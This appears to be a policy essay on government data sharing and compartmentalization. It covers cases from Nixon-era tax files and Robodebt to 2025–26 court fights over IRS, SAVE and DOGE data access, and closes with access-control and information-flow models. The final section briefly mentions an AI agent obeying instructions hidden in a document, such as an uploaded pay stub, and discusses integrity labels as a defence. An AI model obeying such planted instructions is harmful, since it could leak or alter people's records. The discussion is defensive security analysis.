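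The 1976 tax law ended the President's power to open tax returns by order. One of its drafters wrote in Bloomberg Law that presidents of both parties had used the old rules to request individual returns. Today a president must personally sign each request, which must name the taxpayer and give a reason, and must report such requests to a congressional committee. ACUS, the federal body that advises on administrative practice, had recommended in *Internal Revenue Service Procedures* keeping a similar record of every return the IRS sent to the President's office.

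These rules would have made Mollenhoff's request harder to hide. They would have done less to stop Acree, because leaking tax information was already a crime, as Thrower had warned Haldeman and Ehrlichman in 1970. Keeping other agencies out also can't restrain the IRS itself. Until 1973 it had its own unit for investigating political activists, the Special Service Staff, whose investigators didn't need access from another agency because the IRS already held the files. The Church Committee, the Senate's inquiry into intelligence abuses, later examined the unit.

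### People who already had permission

The 1976 law didn't stop IRS employees from looking up people they knew. The agency reported handling 1,515 cases of suspected browsing in fiscal years 1994 and 1995. It fired 23 employees, disciplined 349 and counselled 472. The true number of cases could be higher or lower. GAO's 1997 audit of IRS computer security found that the monitoring software covered only the main taxpayer database and could not reliably distinguish snooping from ordinary work.

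In 1992 Richard Czubinski, who answered taxpayers' questions at the IRS office in Boston, browsed the records of a woman he had dated, a politician who had beaten him in an election, and a prosecutor who had brought a case against his father. A jury convicted him of fraud, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in February 1997 because prosecutors had not shown that he did anything with the information except look at it. Congress closed this gap in August 1997 with the Taxpayer Browsing Protection Act, which made unauthorized inspection of a tax return a crime in itself.

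Separating the IRS from other agencies could not have prevented this. Restricting each employee to the files of taxpayers whose cases they were handling might have. That works for an auditor with forty assigned cases, but it is harder for someone like Czubinski, whose next caller could be anyone in the country. For such a job, the system could ask for a detail that only the caller would know before it opened the file, and supervisors could review the searches afterwards. The food-assistance agent would raise the same difficulty if a state also used it to answer calls from the public.

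The FBI's searches of foreign-intelligence data involved many more people. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. This also picks up messages from Americans who write to them. FBI staff may search their share of this data for an American's name only when the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

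In an opinion released in 2023, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court disclosed that FBI staff had broken this rule more than 278,000 times over several years. They had searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests and for crime victims. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that a foreign government was trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify a search.

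Better checking seems to have worked here. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its software so that searches no longer included section 702 data unless the user asked for it, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted nearly 3 million FBI searches for Americans in the year to November 2021, about 119,000 the next year and about 57,000 the year after that. The first total was unusually high because of an investigation into foreign hacking, and most of the searches in it were not violations. Even so, the drop suggests that many earlier searches happened only because the software included the data by default.

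### Robodebt and SyRI

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people using accurate data that one agency lawfully received from another. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax office records. Where the two differed and the person didn't supply other proof, it spread their annual earnings evenly over the year, a method called "income averaging".

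Australian benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. The shop then has no work for her for the other 13 fortnights, and she receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she was entitled to the full benefit.

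The tax office recorded her income for the year as A$26,000. Averaging spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, as if she had earned A$1,000 in each. On that basis, her benefit should have fallen by A$450, half of A$900, leaving A$50. Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of A$5,850, none of which she owes. To disprove it, she might have to find five-year-old payslips.

The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits don't have them. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the inquiry into the scheme, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that it collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and agreed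 to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", in a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

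Barring the welfare agency from tax data would have prevented Robodebt, but it would also have protected people who really had been overpaid. A smaller change would have been enough: asking the employer for fortnightly figures after each mismatch, before demanding money. In this case more detailed data would have protected people better than less data, which is a point in favour of sharing.

However, Australia already had several checks on the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunal members repeatedly ruled against income averaging while the scheme was running. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government continued for almost three more years. Because the tribunals could cancel one person's debt while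 others still received notices, a check of this kind needs the power to stop the whole program.

In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI could link up to 17 categories of government data, including tax, benefit and housing records, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the people SyRI flagged could check how it worked. The ruling didn't depend on a count of people wrongly accused, so it is weak evidence about how much harm SyRI did. It also left room for a system that links records, provided that outsiders can examine it and the law limits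 the data more tightly.

### The wall before September 11

The best-known argument against compartments comes from the "wall" between intelligence officers and criminal investigators in the United States. An intelligence surveillance warrant required evidence that the target was an agent of a foreign power, but not the evidence of a crime that a normal warrant needs. Courts and Justice Department lawyers worried that prosecutors would use intelligence warrants to avoid the stricter standard. In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures governing when FBI intelligence investigators could share information with prosecutors. Their purpose was respectable and closely resembles purpose limitation in privacy law.

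The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reported in 2004 that officials had "almost immediately misunderstood and misapplied" the procedures. The procedures dealt with contact between the FBI and prosecutors, but many agents came to believe that they also barred FBI intelligence agents from talking to FBI criminal agents, sometimes on the same squad. Others applied them to information that had not come from intelligence warrants. In 2000, after the FBI admitted errors in about 75 warrant applications, the court that issued the warrants made people more nervous by requiring agents to sign a statement that they understood the limits on sharing.

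This confusion mattered in August 2001, when the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, was in the United States. Agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the warship USS *Cole* wanted to help find him. An FBI analyst told them they couldn't, because theirs was a criminal investigation and the information came from intelligence. One agent replied in an email that "someday someone will die". The FBI gave the search to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. On September 11, Mihdhar and his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon.

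According to the Commission, the refusal was a mistake. The New York agents could have looked for Mihdhar as part of the *Cole* case, and the National Security Agency had already approved passing its information to them. The Commission thought investigators might have found the two men with more resources and a different approach, but didn't claim that finding them would have stopped the attacks.

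The Justice Department's inspector general found at least five occasions on which the FBI could have learned about the two men or looked for them sooner. The wall doesn't explain all of these. In January 2000 the CIA knew that Mihdhar had a US visa. An FBI employee working at the CIA drafted a message to tell the FBI, but a CIA officer put it on hold, and nobody sent it. The CIA also waited until August 2001 to have the two men put on a watchlist. No rule about criminal prosecutors required either decision.

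Misreading of the rules explains most of the refusal in August 2001, and poor handling of information within and between the agencies explains much of what happened earlier. I don't think the misreading does much to excuse the compartments, though their defenders sometimes argue that it does because the rules themselves allowed the search.

 

A rule that trained people misread for six years does harm, whoever is to blame. Agents had good reason to think that sharing too much could end their careers, while sharing too little seemed safe. Clearer rules and a lawyer with the authority to answer questions quickly would have done much less harm than removing the barrier.

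### Wider sharing and the diplomatic cables

After the September 11 attacks, the government mostly removed the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations. The Patriot Act of 2001 relaxed the test for intelligence warrants, and in 2002 a special appeals court held that the original surveillance law had never required the wall. The 9/11 Commission urged agencies to replace their "need to know" culture with a "need to share" culture.

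The State Department, for example, made many of its diplomatic reports, known as cables, available on a classified network run by the Defense Department. Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had access to them. In 2010 Manning copied about 250,000 cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents. Some people regard Manning as a whistleblower, but the access controls still failed, because an analyst studying Iraq could download cables from embassies around the world and carry them out on a disc without setting off an alarm.

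The remaining barriers limited the loss, since Top Secret material was sent over other networks and none of it was among the cables. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the consequences for foreign policy would be "fairly modest", although the leak exposed people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. The State Department then cut the link between its cable database and the military network, and in 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to watch for misuse by their own staff.

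A limit on how many cables one account could download would have stopped most of the leak without hiding any relevant cable from an analyst. A rule that gave people the records they needed for their task, and made them get approval for wider access, would have helped with both the wall and the leak, although the two are often treated as opposite lessons. This is because the New York agents needed information about only one man, and Manning did not need a quarter of a million cables to do the job.

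### The present case for sharing

Money is now the main argument for joining records. GAO's *Improper Payments* (2026) puts federal agencies' improper payments at about $186 billion in fiscal year 2025 and about $3 trillion since 2003. About $153 billion of the 2025 total was overpayments. SNAP accounted for $10.2 billion of the total, or 10.9% of the program's spending. The real total may be higher, because some programs make no estimate. Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the cash welfare program that replaced AFDC, makes none because federal officials lack the authority to make states report the necessary data, so the separation of records keeps the government from measuring the problem there.

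These figures don't show how much sharing would save. An improper payment is any payment that an agency should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount, so the category is much broader than fraud. The 2025 total includes $10 billion in underpayments and $14.3 billion in payments that agencies lacked the documents to classify. GAO attributes some of the increase from 2024 to better reporting, and the total was lower than in most other recent years. Agencies can also reduce errors without anyone else's files. Improper payments in traditional Medicare fell by $2.9 billion, and HHS credited better internal controls, including checks before patients receive certain services.

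To catch some errors, though, one agency needs a fact that another holds. Treasury can't tell from its own payment records that a pensioner has died. In February 2026 the President signed a law that permanently requires the Social Security Administration to share its death records with the Treasury system that screens payments. This is a strong example for advocates of sharing, since it prevents an obvious kind of waste and discloses little about the living. It is also quite narrow, because one agency supplies one kind of record for one purpose, and Congress approved it. The main risk is to people whom Social Security has wrongly recorded as dead, so someone still has to check before stopping a payment.

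Other advocates want agencies to share information much more routinely. Paul (2026) argues in *On 9/11’s 25th anniversary, modernizing government starts with remembering our past* that federal agencies still struggle to share information and that the reforms after 2001 could guide the data systems they need for AI. Executive Order 14243, issued in March 2025, likewise presented removing "information silos" as a way to stop waste, fraud and abuse.

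Privacy groups answer that the silos exist to limit the government's power. In Gizmodo's *With Its Destruction of Government Data Silos*, lawyers from two such groups trace the restrictions on sharing to Watergate. The census is a better example for their argument, because the wartime officials wanted records that people had given to a different agency under a promise of secrecy, whereas Nixon's aides went directly to the agency that held the tax files. Anderson also warned in Scientific American that businesses would stop giving the census honest answers if their answers reached regulators, so sharing data can also make it less accurate.

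The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation proposed that an agency should get new access to tax returns only if it shows a compelling need that clearly outweighs the taxpayer's privacy. The death-records law would easily pass a similar test. A request for every agency's files on the grounds that improper payments total $186 billion would fail, because the total doesn't identify which record would have prevented which payment.

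### The cases and the four threats

Unlike the earlier cases, the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, which the government disclosed in 2015, involved outside hackers. They took background-check files on about 21.5 million people, many of whom had described their debts, drug use or mental health to obtain a security clearance. Keeping those files apart from other agencies' records didn't protect them, but it meant the hackers had to break into other systems to get anything else.

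| Case | Threat | Would separation have prevented the harm? | Would better checking have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 1942–43 | New use by the institution | Partly: it held back names until Congress lifted it, but not block-level counts | Unlikely, because the director supported disclosure |
| Nixon and tax files | New use by the institution, with help from insiders | Partly: stricter rules would have hindered formal requests, but not leaks | Partly: a log would have exposed requests, and some officials did refuse |
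| IRS browsing | Insider | Only if it limited each employee to assigned cases | Partly, through reviews of search logs |
| FBI searches | Insider | Yes, but it would also have blocked proper searches | Largely: searches fell sharply after the FBI changed its software and approvals |
| Robodebt | Mistake or wrong goal | Yes, but it would also have hidden real overpayments | Yes, if the checkers could have stopped the scheme |
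| SyRI | Mistake, and new use by the institution | Yes, by preventing the linkage | Possibly, if outsiders could have examined the risk model |
| Wall before September 11 | None of the four: the barrier contributed to the harm | No | Partly, through clearer rules and quick legal answers |
| Diplomatic cables, 2010 | Insider | Largely, by limiting analysts to relevant cables | Largely, through download limits and alarms |
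| Personnel files, 2015 | Outside attacker | Partly: it limited what one break-in could reach | Partly, through earlier detection |

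## Did the legal barriers hold when agencies were ordered to share from 2025?

The legal barriers held only in part. In 2025 federal agencies opened tax, Social Security and personnel records to officials who could not use them before. Lower courts later ruled against all three kinds of sharing, but by then the agencies had already shared the data. In the largest case, over checks on more than 60 million voters, the Supreme Court has let the sharing continue while the government appeals.

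Separate agencies held the records, but they belonged to the same executive branch as the officials who wanted the data. Keeping the records apart therefore depended almost entirely on statutes and on whether officials followed them.

### What Executive Order 14243 commands

*Executive Order 14243*, which President Trump signed on March 20, 2025, directs agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, data and software systems, so that they can find and eliminate waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had 30 days to rescind or change internal guidance that hindered sharing. They also had to list their regulations on access to data, including their Privacy Act notices, and tell OMB which ones should be dropped or changed.

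Another clause requires agency heads to make sure the federal government has "unfettered access" to comprehensive data from every state program that receives federal money, including data held in an outside company's database. SNAP is such a program, so the clause would cover the food-assistance agent's case files.

The order overrides earlier executive orders but could not repeal a statute, so the Privacy Act and section 6103 of the tax code stayed in force. Its main commands apply only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", and someone at each agency still had to decide what those laws allowed.

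The government justified the sharing on financial grounds. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* puts improper payments at $236 billion in fiscal year 2023 and classes 74% of the errors as overpayments. It attributes duplicated work and undetected fraud to restricted data access. Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting team known as the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had made a similar case a month earlier. Rogelberg (2026), in *Judge*, quotes him telling Fox News that government databases "don't talk to each other" and that this was the biggest vulnerability for fraud.

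That is a good argument for sharing death records with the Treasury, but it does little to justify the three exchanges that ended up in court. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted addresses for immigration enforcement, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to check voters' citizenship, and government lawyers defended DOGE's access to personnel files as part of modernizing the workforce. The exchanges also didn't all stem from this order. DOGE began receiving personnel data two months before Trump signed it, and the voter checks followed a separate order issued five days after it.

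### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

Section 6103(i)(2) of the tax code lets the IRS disclose some information for nontax criminal investigations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the other agency must send a written request containing the taxpayer's name and address. The IRS may then give the information only to officers and employees "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or a related proceeding, who may use it only for that purpose. The request must also identify the investigator responsible and explain why the information is relevant, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that brought one of the lawsuits over the agreement.

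ICE has to supply a person's address to get one from the IRS. Even an old address helps the IRS confirm that it has found the right person, and the IRS may have a newer one from that person's latest tax return. The requirement also makes bulk requests harder, because ICE must already know something about each person.

In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem signed an agreement to share data under this exception. The exchange went ahead even though the deal led the acting IRS commissioner to resign, according to Hussein (2026) in *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE 'approximately 42,695 times.'*

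ICE then sent the IRS a file on about 1.28 million people, with fields for each person's name, taxpayer number and address. The IRS used two search methods, and the one that produced most of the matches compared the first name, last name and Social Security number in ICE's file with the name and number in IRS records. If they matched, the IRS disclosed the person's last known address without comparing it with the one ICE had supplied. It checked ICE's address field only for a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a zip code, so an entry reading "Unknown Address" followed by a zip code would have passed.

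In August 2025 the IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses, for about 3.7% of the people ICE had asked about. It had found 42,695 of those addresses by matching names and numbers. In February 2026 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the federal district court in Washington wrote that the IRS had violated section 6103 "approximately 42,695 times", because it had released each of these addresses without first confirming that ICE's request included an address for that person.

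The IRS admitted to a much smaller error. After the disclosure, it found that some of the addresses ICE had supplied were incomplete, for example because they lacked a street name. It estimated that this affected less than 5% of the 47,289 people, or fewer than about 2,400. Its figure is smaller because it covers only people whose addresses were incomplete, while Kollar-Kotelly counted disclosures the IRS had made without checking the address, even if the address turned out to be valid.

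The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the exchange twice in 2026, first for the government and then against it. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, decided in February, immigrant groups challenged the agreement as written, arguing that Congress never meant agencies to use the exception to get addresses alone, or to use it on such a scale. The court found the statute "crystal clear" and concluded that the IRS could disclose an address in response to a proper request. The exception doesn't cover "taxpayer return information", roughly what taxpayers themselves report to the IRS, but under the tax code a taxpayer's identity, including the address, does not count as such information here. The court also held that the agreement only restated existing duties, so it was not the kind of final decision that judges can review.

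The September case, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, concerned what the IRS had actually done. Its matching procedure departed from the agreement, so the court could review it and found that it probably broke the law in two ways. The procedure didn't require ICE to supply an address or restrict the information to people personally and directly engaged in an investigation. The two rulings are compatible. ICE may get an address from the IRS if it makes a proper request, but the IRS had been answering requests without checking that they were proper. Judge Patricia Millett, who had joined the February opinion, made much the same distinction at the hearing in the second case. Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reports that she called the IRS's sworn account of the matching "exhibit A".

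The second violation matters more for automated systems. A government lawyer told Kollar-Kotelly that a single ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. At one minute each, reviewing them would take almost 20 working weeks. The government argued that an officer could be personally and directly engaged in an investigation that begins with "a high-level view of agency data". If the courts had accepted this, an official in charge of an AI agent could arguably have counted as engaged in every case the agent opened. The D.C. Circuit instead called the automated review of millions of records, with no individual checks, a "far cry" from how agencies are supposed to share data, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

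A separate case in Massachusetts dealt with what happened after ICE received the addresses. The exception covers criminal investigations, but ICE also carries out civil enforcement, including deportations. *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Judge Indira Talwani found ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping the two uses apart. A limit on how data may be used gives little protection if the recipient can't follow it, even if the sender checks each request carefully. In February 2026 Talwani barred ICE and DHS from viewing, copying or using the addresses.

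The government's defence deserves some weight, especially since the D.C. Circuit accepted its reading of the statute in *Centro*. The government's lawyers also say that the agreement covers only people under final orders to leave the country, and that the law already requires noncitizens to give DHS their current address. The second point helps the government only a little, because ICE would have had little use for the IRS's addresses if its own were up to date. The government also dismissed fears of misidentification as speculation that officials would make errors, although it had admitted to some errors in the same case.

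The government appealed Talwani's order to the First Circuit. At a hearing in October 2026, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's use of the exception could give it access to nearly anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

### Citizenship checks on voters

Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens applying for benefits. For almost four decades it mainly searched DHS records, according to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Agencies normally looked up one person at a time, using a DHS-issued identifier. SAVE could not search by Social Security number, and it usually could not confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States,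 because DHS had no immigration files on them.

In 2025 DHS connected SAVE to Social Security Administration (SSA) records and let states search for many people at once. A state now uploads names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS forwards them to the SSA, which reports whether each detail matches its records, whether it lists the person as a citizen, and whether the person has died. If the state supplied only part of a Social Security number, the SSA gives DHS the whole number. DHS then tells the state that the person is a citizen, that the person has died, or that it needs more information.

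A state agent deciding food-assistance cases might well use SAVE, since its original purpose was to check immigration status for benefits. DHS keeps a record of each SAVE case for ten years, so a check made only for one household's food-assistance case would leave a record at the department that runs immigration enforcement.

By April 2026, the new SAVE system had checked more than 60 million voters' records and flagged 21,000 people as potential noncitizens, according to *Federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026). That is fewer than one voter in 2,800. *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (Swenson and Hussein, 2026) puts the number of registrations checked at 67 million or more, from at least 25 states.

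A flag, like a raw hit in Project Match, doesn't prove anything against the person. Some of the 21,000 flagged were citizens, though the total doesn't show how many. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa, became a US citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalized. Texas ran its voter list through SAVE and got more than 2,700 flags, including one for Nel. Officials removed him from the rolls because he didn't respond in time to a letter asking for proof of citizenship. They reinstated him after he renewed his passport and showed it to them.

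Such mistakes are predictable. An immigrant with a Social Security number who becomes a citizen doesn't have to tell the SSA, because the change may not affect any benefit. One of the plaintiffs, a naturalized citizen in Virginia, tried and failed to update the record. The SSA had cautioned that its citizenship data are accurate for its own programs but may be out of date for other uses. DHS had also warned that problems with the data could produce "incomplete or false results". The bank records that misled Massachusetts welfare officials in 1982 had the same weakness.

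Voter registration isn't a benefit program, so the safeguards in the 1988 matching law probably don't help voters, who have to supply the proof themselves if they are flagged.

The League of Women Voters and other plaintiffs sued in September 2025. DHS and the SSA published Privacy Act notices only after that, when the new system had been running for months. The agencies received tens of thousands of negative comments but didn't change their plans. The notices are supposed to let people object before an agency starts using their records in a new way, so publishing them late defeated much of their purpose.

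On June 22, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the plaintiffs and set aside the expanded system. She found that DHS had no authority to create it, that it violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, and that the agencies had acted arbitrarily. In a later opinion, *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), she wrote that the case concerned the "unlawful creation of a centralized federal database".

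The government answered in its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) that no law stops it from telling states whether it can verify a voter's citizenship. It also argued that any harm came from state officials, who decide what to do with a SAVE response. States do make the final decision, and they have a legitimate duty to keep accurate voter rolls. But they run the checks intending to act on the results, and DHS tells election officials to seek proof of citizenship from anyone whose citizenship SAVE can't confirm. The D.C. Circuit thought the states' reaction was predictable enough for the voters to sue the federal government.

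On September 4 that court voted two to one not to let the system run during the appeal, partly because the government had not made its main arguments about the Social Security Act until after it had lost in the district court. The government had also relied on a 1996 immigration law that requires DHS to answer states' questions about citizenship, but the majority replied that DHS could answer them without using records that another law makes confidential. It added that elsewhere in the same 1996 legislation, Congress had expressly allowed the SSA to match names and numbers for employers, so Congress evidently knew how to authorize this kind of matching.

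Three weeks later, the Supreme Court put Sooknanan's ruling on hold in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The unsigned opinion relied heavily on two other parts of the same immigration law, under which, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, no agency or official may restrict a government body from sending DHS information about a person's citizenship or immigration status. The Court concluded that this probably overrides confidentiality rules elsewhere, including those in the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act.

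Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. Jackson argued that the 1996 law restrains officials and agencies, whereas here an act of Congress restricts the disclosure. The majority called the distinction "illusory", because an official who cites a statute to refuse a request is also restricting the exchange. That reply is reasonable, but it turns a rule against obstructive officials into an exception that the privacy laws don't mention. The D.C. Circuit's point about employers seems stronger evidence of what Congress intended.

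The Court decided only what was likely, and its order lasts until the appeals end. If its reasoning survives, it could matter a good deal for the food-assistance agent. The 1996 law applies to state as well as federal agencies, so even a state that strictly compartmentalized its SNAP files might be legally unable to stop its SNAP office from sending applicants' immigration status to DHS. The law covers only citizenship and immigration status, so income and medical records seem to fall outside it.

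### Personnel and Social Security records opened to DOGE

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) holds records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. Hackers had stolen background-check files from OPM before it began giving DOGE staff broad access to its systems in January 2025. The government said the DOGE staff needed employee records, background checks, medical files and banking information to modernize the workforce.

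On October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote of a federal court in New York ruled that OPM had broken two provisions of the Privacy Act. One restricts the disclosure of personal records between agencies, and the other requires agencies to keep records secure and confidential (Trujillo, 2026, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*). Trujillo writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that welcomed the ruling.

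Cote found nothing in the record to support the claim that modernization was the reason for the access. Earlier modernization projects hadn't required such files, and the government never connected the access to DOGE staff's duties, as even the most basic form of need to know requires.

The government's main defence was that the case no longer mattered, because DOGE was no longer a central organization and OPM had withdrawn its access. Cote rejected this argument and wrote that the defendants "barely defend" the legality of what they had done. She has not yet decided on a remedy. The ruling is strong evidence that OPM opened its files too widely, but the violations were the access and the poor safeguards, so it is not a finding that anyone misused a particular person's record.

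By contrast, the legal barrier around Social Security records has not held so far. A lower court barred the agency from opening its databases to outsiders brought in by the administration, but the Supreme Court stayed that injunction in 2025. A critic of the administration, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), predicts that it will eventually lose this case and several others in which the Court granted similar stays, but complains that in the meantime the President can do what the lower courts had forbidden. A stay doesn't settle whether sharing is lawful, but it may matter as much as the final judgment to the people in the files, because staff can read and copy their records while the case continues.

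### How long the rulings took, and what they could undo

| Records | Sharing began | Ruling against it | Time between | Data already shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax addresses | August 2025 | November 2025 (preliminary) | 3 to 4 months | A later order bars ICE from using the addresses |
| Expanded SAVE | May 2025 | June 2026 (now on hold) | About 13 months | States can download results, and DHS keeps each case for ten years |
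| OPM personnel files | January 2025 | October 2026 (final ruling by the trial court) | About 21 months | OPM has ended DOGE's access, and the court has yet to choose a remedy |

Kollar-Kotelly acted fastest, partly because the case was already before her. The plaintiffs had sued the IRS in February 2025, originally over DOGE, and asked for an injunction after the exchange with ICE began. Even so, the IRS sent ICE all 47,289 addresses before she ruled. In the SAVE case, Sooknanan refused early relief in November 2025 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm, so states could keep running checks for another seven months.

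None of these rulings could reliably bring the data back. Talwani ordered ICE not to use the addresses, but the order depends on the cooperation of an agency that she had found unable to separate its criminal and civil work. A ruling against SAVE can stop new searches, but it can't by itself retrieve a results file from a state's computers. OPM could cancel DOGE's logins, but that wouldn't delete any copies DOGE staff had made. In the tax case, the D.C. Circuit wrote that unlawful disclosures would likely be "difficult or impossible to remedy".

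For that reason, the most useful part of Kollar-Kotelly's order may be the requirement that the IRS notify the court before disclosing more addresses. The IRS can file the notice under seal so suspects don't learn about an investigation. The government called the order "highly unusual and harmful", and the D.C. Circuit called that argument "weak sauce". The judges also warned that officials who willfully break section 6103 face "steep civil and criminal consequences". The threat of punishment can deter officials who know the law, but advance notice gives a judge the chance to stop both deliberate and mistaken disclosures.

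## What can a barrier to information flow guarantee?

Judge Talwani's order against using the tax addresses came after ICE had received them. Access control in computer systems has the same difficulty, because it restricts who may open a file but not what the reader does with the contents. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives an example in which Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a confidential file. Dick copies the contents into a new file and, because he created it, can give Harry permission to read it. Harry gets the information even though the system enforced every permission Tom set.

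Even if Dick is honest, Harry could give him a text editor that secretly makes the copy while Dick works. Such a program is called a Trojan horse, and an AI agent that obeys hidden instructions in a document can do the same damage. Studying the permissions in advance may not help. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) cites a result that, in general, there may be no procedure for telling whether a right to use a file will eventually leak to a given program.

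Information-flow control instead labels the data and restricts where the data, and anything derived from it, may go. Researchers working for the US military developed much of the theory in the 1970s. The method's guarantees depend on assumptions that a food-assistance office would find hard to meet.

### Rules for secrecy and rules for trust

In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) wanted to guarantee that no program could get information without both a suitable clearance and a need to know. They divided a computer into subjects, which are running programs, and objects, such as files. Each has a label made up of a level, such as Secret, and a set of need-to-know categories, such as project numbers. A subject can read an object only if the subject's label "dominates" the object's, meaning that its level is at least as high and it includes all of the object's categories. A Top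 Secret program with access only to project A therefore can't read a Secret file about project B.

The model that computer scientists now teach under their names has two main rules. Sandhu writes λ for a label and ≥ for "dominates":

- A subject s may read an object o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- A subject s may write to an object o only if λ(o) ≥ λ(s).

The reading rule is usually called "no read up" (Portland State University lecture notes, 2008). The writing rule, "no write down", defeats Harry's text editor. Suppose Tom and Dick have Secret clearance and Harry has none. If Dick runs the editor at the Secret level, any file it writes must be Secret or higher, so Harry can't open the copy. If Dick runs it at the unclassified level, it can't read Tom's file. Nobody has to inspect the editor's code, because the rules treat anything a program writes as if it could contain anything the program has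 read. The rules wouldn't help if Harry also had Secret clearance.

The writing rule applies to programs, not people. An officer with Secret clearance can log in at the unclassified level and write an unclassified memo, and the model relies on her not to put secrets in it from memory.

Bell and LaPadula's rules also let an unclassified program overwrite a Secret file that it can't read. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) addresses this kind of damage by labeling data according to how far it can be trusted. Under its "strict integrity" policy, which reverses Bell and LaPadula's rules, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and may change only data no more trustworthy than itself. The limit on writing stops direct attacks, which the report compares to an assault with a knife, and the limit on reading stops indirect ones,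 which it compares to poison hidden in food.

In the food-assistance office, a pay stub that an applicant uploads would have a low trust label, and the official eligibility record would have a high one. A program that had read the stub couldn't change the record, so instructions hidden in the stub couldn't affect it. But the program also couldn't copy the income figure into the record. A caseworker would have to check the stub and enter the figure herself.

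An office can enforce both sets of rules if it gives each file separate labels for secrecy and trust. Sandhu points out that a single label for both would restrict a program to reading and writing at its own level, so the levels would again be completely isolated from each other.

### What label does combined data get?

Denning generalized these ideas from military ranks to any set of labels. She wrote A → B if information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and A ⊕ B for the "join", the label on anything computed from information labelled A and information labelled B. The join must be the least restrictive label that still respects both originals. A program may store a value computed from files a and b in file c only if the join of the labels on a and b may flow to the label on c. A finite set of labels with such a join for every pair, and a lowest label for public information, forms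 a lattice.

The labels can simply be lists of permitted readers. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, which applies labels to the commands an AI agent runs, give this example. If A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read something derived from both:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

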